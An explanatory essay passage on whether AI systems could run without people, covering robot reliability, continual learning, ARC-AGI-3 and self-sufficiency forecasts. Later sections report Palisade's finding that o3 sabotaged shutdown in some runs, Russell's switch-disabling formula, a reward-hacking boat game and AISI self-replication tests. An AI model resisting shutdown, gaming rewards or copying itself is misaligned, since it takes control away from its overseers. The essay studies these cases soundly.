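These percentages measure different things, and none of them directly gives the time between interventions. If a robot handles n items an hour, succeeds with probability p, and needs a person after every failure, the average time between interventions is

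1 / (n(1 − p)) hours

A robot that handles 165 items an hour with 99% success fails about once every 36 minutes. At 99.9% it fails about every six hours, and at 99.99% about every two and a half days of continuous work. So a robot with an impressive success rate may still need somebody nearby all day. If Ultra's 96.4% is the share of time its robots ran without human control, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after at most 27 such robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time. Waymo's cars did need help at the same time during the San Francisco blackout.

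A company can also choose which run to publish. A robot with a 99% success rate has about a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row, so a team that tried repeatedly could easily film such a run. Packing 1,800 blocks in a row is much better evidence, because a robot with a 99% success rate would have only about a one in 70 million chance of doing it. GEN-1 must therefore be far more reliable than 99% at packing blocks.

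### Tests by outsiders

Results from outside the companies are lower, though they mostly concern older or smaller models. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes an academic test of seven models in standardised boxes with controlled lighting. ACT, a small imitation model from 2023, succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts in familiar conditions and 3 of 40 in unfamiliar ones. In October, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reported that π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025, averaged 65% on four real-robot tasks. A new competing model averaged 78.8%, but its developers ran the comparison.

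Academic developers also get much better results on simple tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that its own model scored 92.5% on short one-arm tasks and 72% on two-arm tasks such as folding trousers. Each task had only ten trials, so either figure could easily be several points off.

Unfamiliar work is still a serious problem for robots. In a simulated kitchen, the World Dreamer model scored 80.8% on single familiar tasks and 30.6% on combinations it had not trained on. Physical Intelligence designed *π0.7* (2026) to recombine what it has learned. It matched the company's specialised models on tasks involving coffee, laundry and boxes, but BusinessGhana reports that its success with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% only after the researchers reworded the instructions. *π0.7* also can't carry out a long job from a single command. Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August, can learn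 a movement from one demonstration, though IoT Tech News (2026) calls its success rates modest and the tasks short and simple.

Outsiders should soon be able to test robots better. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other people run its latest models on their own robots. The American standards agency NIST and others are planning humanoid challenges for a conference in December, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Those challenges could help people assess companies such as Figure, whose videos of its Helix 02 software show impressive movements but can't show how often the robot fails.

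### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure are training humanoids on the wrong data. These companies record people's hands on video and expect a network to learn from the movements, but video doesn't record what the hands feel.

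A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long.

Brooks's main argument is that robots have no large collection of touch data to learn from. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge collections of data, but people had first worked out how to record and prepare that data. Telephone engineers, for instance, had learned which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, so there is no standard way to record what a fingertip feels, store it and play it back. Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

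He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same investors. But the people who disagree with him have commercial interests too, and none of these interests change the physiology.

The most interesting reply comes from Holson, who works with Brooks and used to think that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. The Physical Intelligence robot did both with cameras alone. As he told Scientific American, a camera near the gripper can show the rubber fingers and the object bending, and the model can infer the forces from that. For a simple spring-like finger, the force is

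F = kx

where k is the stiffness and x is how far the finger bends. If a force of 2 newtons bends the finger by 1 millimetre, a camera that can detect a tenth of a millimetre can detect 0.2 newtons, about the weight of a 20-gram object. This works only while the camera can see the finger. It would be much less useful for a technician's robot reaching behind a server to plug in a cable.

Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, compares this approach to self-driving cars, whose cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways but are supplemented by radar and laser sensors. A robot hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Video of people is also more useful than Brooks's argument suggests. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that in Physical Intelligence's tests, adding such video roughly doubled performance in some situations that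 only the human videos covered. Generalist AI says it trained the base model for GEN-1 without robot data, using data from devices worn by people doing millions of activities. Those devices may record more than a camera would, so GEN-1 isn't a clean test of learning from video.

Brooks probably underestimated what robots could do with cameras, but a 52% success rate is still far from human dexterity. In his match experiment, the woman lit the match with numb fingertips, so touch wasn't strictly necessary, but she took four times as long, which would be too slow for factory work.

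### Bodies or brains?

Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful today mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, particularly the hands. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, and his colleague Tobi Springenberg agree with Cotra in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, but Sequoia has invested in their company, which sells control software.

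If a skilled person can do a job with the robot by remote control but the robot can't do it alone, the software is the limit. If the person can't do it either, the limit is the robot's body or the controls. By this test, software was the main limit in most of Holson's tasks, because people could operate the robot well enough to record examples. Two tasks were impossible with the robot's existing body, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

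The test demands less of a robot's hardware than it appears to, because Holson chose household tasks, and two-fingered grippers can do many of those. Brooks says no one has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. His own industry mostly uses suction cups or grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

People can also change the job to suit the robot. Brooks notes that delivery companies' soft packages developed together with the suction cups that lift them. Lee similarly suggests that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. At first, people would have to do all that rebuilding.

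### Wear, batteries and repairs

A robot with perfect control software could still be useless if it broke every few days. Lee considers this a large and separate obstacle. He compares the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days.

Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. Lee visited one of its sites six years before his discussion with Cotra and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Starship put its fleet at about 2,700 in October 2025. Lee isn't sure why it didn't grow faster, but he suspects the cost of making the robots reliable, the labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits. The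 robots didn't need a major hardware breakthrough, which gives more reason to doubt that humanoids will spread quickly. But lunch delivery is a low-value job, and a robot that could keep a chip factory running would justify much more expensive repairs.

Figures on durability are scarce and come mostly from manufacturers. Elite Robots (2026) claims that the arms Generalist used run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures, which is over 11 years of continuous work, but these arms are bolted in place and have no legs or battery. With 1,000 such arms, one would fail about every four days. Figure reported that its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of running time, which is about eight months of work for a full-time worker. The forearm failed most often.

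Limited battery life is easier to work around. Figure claims its newer robot runs for about five hours per charge. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown a humanoid that changes its own battery in about three minutes, so a second battery can charge while the robot works. Batteries still wear out after some years, and a factory then has to make new ones.

Robots that break often could keep each other running only if factories kept making spare parts. Suppose that ten million humanoids each break once a week, that another robot can repair each one in four hours, and that every robot works 140 hours a week. Repairs would take only 4/140, or about 3%, of the robots' working time. But if each repair used one new part, the fleet would need 520 million parts a year.

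The parts may also stay expensive. Chips became cheaper because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a machine that lifts heavy boxes can't shrink in the same way because it has to be strong enough to lift them. Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), guesses that this kind of machinery might at best become four times cheaper. Mass production could cut costs without making the parts smaller, as it did for cars.

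### Factories with the lights off

Some factories already run for long periods with nobody on the floor, and they don't need humanoid robots. FANUC, a Japanese company, has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and these robots can reportedly work for up to 30 days without supervision. That counts as a month of unattended operation under the definition used for AI agents. People still bring in materials, take away products and repair the machines.

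Most automated factories have more staff than the nickname "lights-out" suggests. In 2012 a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands had 128 robot arms and still employed several dozen people per shift, about a tenth as many as a comparable plant in China. Lee expects this pattern to continue, because a fixed arm is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid. The cheapest arrangement is often for an arm to do 90% of a task and a person to bring the next box of parts.

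Data centres use robots in the same limited way. For decades, large archives have stored data on magnetic tape in cabinets where a robot finds the right cartridge and loads it into a drive. The robot is reliable because every cartridge has the same shape and a known place. Servers are harder for robots to work on because cables get in the way and parts differ between models. Microsoft researchers have built prototype robots that handle and clean the optical plugs on network cables, a common source of faults. But technicians still do most repairs, and people also have to repair the robots.

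A company could design an entire data centre like a tape archive, with servers that slide out and connect without loose cables, so that a robot could swap them. That might be quicker than waiting for a robot with humanlike hands. But it would help only in new buildings, and a robot that swaps servers can't repair the power station or clear a blocked pipe in the cooling plant.

### How many humanoids are there?

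Few humanoid robots have been built so far. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them Chinese. Cotra likewise speaks of thousands or tens of thousands. For comparison, factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, mostly arms and other machines built for particular kinds of work.

There is no reliable worldwide total for 2026, and companies' own figures can be hard to interpret. For example, Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves heavy plastic boxes in warehouses. The design company ZURB describes "roughly 1,000 robots rented monthly" to customers including Amazon and Toyota, which could mean robots already at work or robots on order. Shipment figures are a poor measure of useful work in any case, because many of the Chinese robots go to universities and laboratories, where staff are still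 trying to find out what they can do.

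## Do current systems lack something that general competence requires?

Even a robot with perfect hands would need a controller that could cope with work nobody had prepared it for. Some researchers think today's AI systems won't become generally competent in this way, however large developers make them, because they lack something. The usual suggestions are the ability to learn on the job, the ability to handle the unfamiliar, and a stake in their own survival. If one of these is both missing and necessary, people will have to keep supplying it, for instance by retraining a model whenever its work changes.

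### Learning on the job

A language model's weights don't change while it works, whereas a person in a new job improves with practice. Cotra lists learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the abilities where agents still lag behind people. She thinks this helps explain why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks. Claudius, an agent that ran a shop, looks like an example. It promised to stop giving discounts but was offering them again within days.

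Companies could train a model while people use it, but they rarely do. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new ruins what a network could do before. Researchers described the problem in 1989, and it can occur even in a network with two weights.

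Suppose the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and the network correctly gives 2 when both inputs are 1. It then has to learn to give 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the output. The new answer is right, but the network now gives 4 for the old inputs. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, and training would have found them if the old example had stayed in the training data.

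Almost every weight in a large language model serves many abilities, so training the model on something new can make it forget what it learned before. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that this forgetting gets worse as models grow. Developers can reduce it by mixing in old examples, but someone has to choose those examples. Someone also has to test the changed model, because it is no longer the one that passed the safety tests. Millions of customers normally share the same weights, so a lesson from one would affect all the others. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people it talked to, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages.

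### What notes can replace

Agents keep most of what they learn as text instead. A model can use anything in its context window, the stretch of text it receives as input, and it can pick up a new pattern from a few examples there. When the text gets too long, the software can drop the oldest part or have the model summarise it, which developers call compaction. The model can also save notes in a file and read them the next day. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts both kinds of learning into one formula:

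(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the agent stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates them. In most deployed agents, only s changes.

Notes work well for facts, such as which day a supplier closes, but it is much harder to write down how to tell a joking customer from an angry one.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The fewer queries the agent needs, the higher its score. Halfway through, the database changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Each agent also does the task without any memory of earlier questions, and its gain is

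(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context did best, averaging 25.4% across the six tasks. The same model with a notepad averaged 18.2%. Systems built to manage memory mostly did no better than keeping the whole history. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gained 20.1%, while one of the memory systems gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. A common failure was sticking to an early mistake after feedback had shown it was wrong. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have no clearly defined best way to learn, so 25.4% doesn't mean that a person would learn four times as much.

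*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic office work. It has 120 series of five assignments, each set in one job, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. These numbers look like a failure to learn, but an agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment would do about as well:

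(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46%

and it would complete 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the series. The two totals therefore contain no sign that the agent improved as it went along. They can't rule it out either, because later assignments may be harder.

### Changing the weights

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) directly compared keeping notes with changing weights. It used small puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Across 200 puzzles, 25 rules recurred, each time with a new grid. A system received one penalty point for every worked example it requested and every wrong answer, and 16 points if it failed the puzzle. The team then stopped each system from learning and tested it on new puzzles with the old rules and on 100 puzzles with rules that had not appeared before. The table shows the share of penalty points each system avoided, compared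 with a version that started every puzzle with no memory.

| What the system kept | Model | Saved on old rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | GLM-5.3 Flash | 12% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert advice on what to store | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| Every worked example, replayed automatically | Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | −1% |
| Changed weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

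Only changing the weights clearly helped with new rules, since the 7% is within the margin of error. But Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model working from expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried to train Qwen on rewards and on its own answers, but neither method worked. Their result is closer to a trainee copying an instructor than to a worker learning from experience. The models were also small, and the study used a single fixed sequence of puzzles for all the systems.

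Other researchers are trying to do without the instructor. *CLaaS* updates a model's weights from feedback it gets while in use, and replays older experiences. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a design called Hope, in which some parts of the memory change quickly and others slowly, so that new lessons need not overwrite old ones. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more unusual attempt, in which a model with 27 billion weights could edit them directly, with the training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had reproduced the result by late November.

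People who think that fixed weights are good enough can reply that AI systems pool their experience in a way that people can't. A company can train one model on lessons from a million conversations and give the result to every copy, whereas nobody can copy what one shop assistant has learned into another's brain. In Lenton and colleagues' test, a model that learned from two or four users at once coped better with new rules than one that learned from a single user. If retraining every few weeks is fast enough for most work, it may not matter that a single copy learns little in between. However, people currently choose what goes into each round of retraining.

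A long trial comparing agents with human beginners could settle this. New employees and agents would do the same unfamiliar job for six months, then get assignments that neither group had seen. If agents with fixed weights and good notes improved as much as the people did, changing the weights would be unnecessary. If the agents stopped improving after the first week, no matter how large the model and its context were, they would lack something that general competence requires.

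### Chollet and LeCun on the unfamiliar

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Very roughly,

intelligence ≈ skill gained at new tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

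His full formula also gives more credit for tasks less like those the system has met before. AlphaZero does badly by this measure. A person who plays ten games of chess a day for twenty years plays 73,000 games, and AlphaZero needed 600 times as many.

Chollet designed the ARC grid puzzles, which Lenton and colleagues later adapted. The puzzles rely only on ideas that he thinks everyone has, such as objects and simple geometry. Language models did poorly at them until late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues that this reasoning still works only where a model has plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of the subject. That contrast seems too sharp, because few people reason well about a subject like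 contract law when they first encounter it.

Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different explanation for why language models struggle with the unfamiliar. He thinks they lack a world model, which is a way of predicting what an action will do:

s′ = f(s, a)

where s is the present state of the world, a is an action and s′ is the state that follows. A system with a good f can try out plans in its head and choose the one that ends best. The rules of chess give AlphaZero its f, but nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed learning f by prediction in an abstract form. The system would predict that a dropped glass will break but not where every splinter will land.

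LeCun thinks text is too poor a source for this. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in some 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, so

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one second of video is nearly the same as the next. Better evidence came in 2025 from Meta's V-JEPA 2, which trained on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. These were simple movements, though, and the company developing a method is rarely its harshest critic.

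A language model might also learn a world model without anyone training it to. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from numbers inside the network, and when they altered those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So text can be enough for a language model to learn a model of a world as small as an Othello board.

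### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. ARC Prize tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed it on their first attempt. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, though an average person scores much less.

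If a person needs h moves to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus, up to a limit, for beating the person. An AI that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, finishing the first level at a human pace earns only about 7% of the total.

In March 2026 the best score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize adopted a less demanding human baseline in April, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised table with 0.50%.

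The early failures seemed to support LeCun. ARC Prize studied 160 games played by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one of these games, in which Opus had identified by its sixth move that one control turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should turn the bucket before pouring. The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout.

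Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can keep between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compacted long histories.

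| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is mostly about memory. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its own best Standard score by 34 points, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. With its reasoning kept and its history compacted, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (The public games are easier than the private ones used for official results, so 38.3%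 doesn't beat Opus 5's 30.2%.)

A harness can also give a model an unfair advantage by containing a strategy. Researchers at Duke University wrote one that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Astra's adapter is acceptable by that rule. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with its rivals, since all of them can use the Standard harness. The 99.9% is better for judging whether an AI system can master an unfamiliar game at all, because the human testers also remembered their thinking from the previous move.

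Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could complete. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It also built, at least in its notes, the kind of model that its predecessors had failed to build. In its own shorthand, it recorded where the objects were, what each control did, and the order of the next few moves. When it could also run code, it wrote small simulators of the games and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen.

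After this, nobody can reasonably claim that language models are unable to work out the rules of a new environment, but weaker versions of the claim remain defensible. The test counts moves but not thinking, and Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with less than $13 plus a small bonus for a human tester. The test also leaves out a model's earlier experience, which Chollet's definition counts against the learner. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling the earlier ARC tests. One model used the right colour for each number in a puzzle without being told the code. Astra may similarly have practised on thousands of games like these, and outsiders can't easily check.

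The games are also deterministic, nothing happens in them until the player acts, and there is a definite way to win. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested reacted badly when their first ideas failed, and their tasks had no win condition to find. Those agents ran on older models, so repeating the test with Astra would be informative.

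A better test of Chollet's view would use a kind of task that didn't exist when the model was trained, with chance events and no fixed goal. LeCun's view needs a physical test, since he is mostly concerned with continuous, messy surroundings where touch and movement matter. If robots controlled by language models learned their way around unfamiliar kitchens as quickly as people do, without a separate world model trained on video, he would be wrong about what general competence requires.

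### A stake in its own survival

Astra had nothing at stake when it lost a game. Some biologists and philosophers think this shows that it lacks something more basic, because nothing matters to a system that has no life to sustain.

The idea goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis, or self-making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

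Ezequiel Di Paolo, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, added in 2005 that self-making alone isn't enough for a system to have a goal, since no condition is better or worse for a system that simply persists until it breaks. The system must also detect when it is drifting towards its limits and act to prevent it, an ability he called adaptivity. A bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it, and no designer had to decide that.

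Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this view, known as enactivism, to robots in 2009. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when the battery is low, which looks like hunger. But an engineer chose the threshold, and if the robot ignores it and stops under the sofa, it comes back unchanged as soon as somebody charges it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to the system itself.
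2. It can matter only to a system that would cease to exist if it stopped maintaining itself.
3. People maintain today's AI systems.
4. So the goals of those systems belong to the people who build and use them.

This makes dependence on people central to the question of what AI systems are, but it doesn't explain why they should be less competent. To explain that, the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that an organism's needs determine which of the endless things it could attend to are relevant, while an algorithm can only solve a problem that someone has already framed for it. If he is right, AI systems will always need people to decide what the problem is.

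Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on biology. His 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* describes three fallacies behind the idea of an autonomous machine: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires and a motive to preserve themselves, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* describes one of his examples, a program that played a boat-racing game by circling the course to collect points instead of finishing the race. Mueller treats this as a fault in the reward, which people can correct by reprogramming the machine.

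He is right that the program had no will of its own, but the example doesn't help his argument much. The program successfully pursued something its makers didn't want, and the boat would have taken the same course whether we call that a goal or a glitch.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would say that it was a goal. On their view, a system has a goal if it reliably acts to bring something about and finds another way when something blocks it. Where the goal came from is a separate matter. People's hunger is their own, even though it came from natural selection. People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with keeping themselves alive, and some die for them. Enactivists reply that such people are maintaining something else, such as a social identity. That may be true, but it extends step 2 far beyond the case of a cell and its membrane.

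Nor does a system need to care about survival to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead. Suppose that completing the task is worth V to the robot, someone will switch it off first with probability p, and disabling the switch costs c. A robot that only maximises the expected value of the task will disable the switch whenever

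pV > c

The robot's own existence has no value in this formula. It matters only as a means to the coffee.

Something like this has happened in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions, stating that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models complied. That fits an attachment to the task better than a fear of death. Mueller could therefore be right that machines have no motive to preserve themselves and still be wrong to expect that they will never resist being switched off.

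Jaeger's claim about relevance is harder to judge. Language models can pick out what matters in a contract or a crash report, although this ability may come from the living people who wrote their training text. One could test the claim by having two copies of an agent run identical businesses. If its business failed, one copy's computer would shut down permanently, while the other copy would only receive a low score. If both got the same information, they would presumably behave the same. An enactivist could answer that the first copy still doesn't make its own parts, and so has no real stake either. But the missing property might then make no difference to what the agent does, in which case general competence wouldn't require it.

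The argument also offers less reassurance about self-sufficient AI systems than about current ones. A self-sufficient population of AI systems, in Cotra's sense, would make its own chips, robots and power stations, and would fall apart if it stopped making them. It would therefore come much closer to meeting step 2 than any current system does.

### Missing kinds of ability or shortfalls of degree?

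If current systems have an ability but not enough of it, the gap should shrink as developers do more of what they already do. The gap in handling unfamiliar situations has shrunk this way, at least in closed games. The best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between spring and September, and as far as outsiders know, Astra is still a language model trained in broadly the usual way.

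Having a stake in survival is a difference in kind, but probably not a kind of ability.

Of the three possible gaps, learning on the job is the most likely to be real. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, better notes helped a great deal with familiar rules but hardly at all with new ones, while changing the model's weights helped with both, even in a small model. Developers already change weights to build every model, but they lack a dependable way to do it continuously from an agent's own experience, without people choosing what it learns or checking what it has forgotten. Until they find one, a model cut off from its developers would have to rely on what it knew at the end of its training and whatever it could fit in its notes.

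## When could AI systems keep going with no people at all?

A model cut off from its developers could keep answering questions only as long as its computers ran. Keeping them running without people would be very hard. A model could much more easily persist as software on machines that people still maintain.

### Copies on other people's computers

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives results from tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 component tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

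A model can do well at each stage and still be unlikely to complete them all, because it would have to finish several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The real odds in 2025 were probably lower, because the tasks were simplified and the models did worst at the later stages, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also points out. But those models are now more than a year old, and today's best would probably score higher.

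Even if the model succeeded completely, it would depend on people as much as a computer worm does. If everyone died, most of the computers holding its copies would lose electricity within days or weeks.

### What counts as self-sufficient

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a much harder milestone, full self-sufficiency. If every human being suddenly died, a population of AI systems would have to survive along with its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. This whole system must also be able to keep making more copies of itself until it approaches hard physical limits.

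She proposed this milestone because people kept arguing about whether AI companies had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. That term is vague enough for both sides to be right. It is much harder to argue that today's AI systems could survive a plague that killed everyone.

Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to repair power lines, cooling plants and buildings. They would also have to multiply. At first they might do that by shrinking their models so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips. In the longer run they would also have to make scientific discoveries, because they would use up the best ores, heat or pollute their surroundings, and face rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

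This test requires more than keeping going. A population of AI systems that replaced every worn part for a thousand years but never grew would fail it, and so would one that ran for thirty years on salvaged chips.

The definition also depends on deployment, because the robots have to be in place when the people die. Cotra considers this an advantage, since a definition based on ability alone would hide disagreements about how long deployment will take. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

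### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

In their discussion, Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than you would guess from these numbers. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expects a shortage of robot bodies instead, and thinks the practical obstacles to building and maintaining them will take a long time to overcome.

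Cotra and Lee disagree partly because they expect the last manual jobs to disappear in different ways. Cotra reasons from software, where people wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but later automated programming, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training one model on a very broad range of text. She expects general-purpose robots to take over mining, construction and repairs in a similar way. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with people who do the remaining few per cent of the work. Cotra's comparison is fair, but the text for language models already existed, while robot companies still have to record most of the movements they train on.

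They also disagree about whether the profit motive will lead to full automation. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers, because if it wouldn't, the owner would save only their salaries. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects that tacit knowledge is scarcer than routine labour.

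The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, asked who would bother to automate production of the thousands of obscure components that a chip factory depends on. Cotra again pointed to general-purpose robots, so her forecast depends heavily on them.

Lee also cites the history of self-driving cars. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but he still expects the company to need years to replace most taxis.

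Cotra also describes a route that might not need large robots. AI systems much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research and develop tiny, self-copying machines partly based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. He points out that aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. AI systems of the kind Cotra describes don't exist, so there is little evidence about how fast they would invent things. This makes a forecast as low as Lee's hard to justify and part of Cotra's hard to check.

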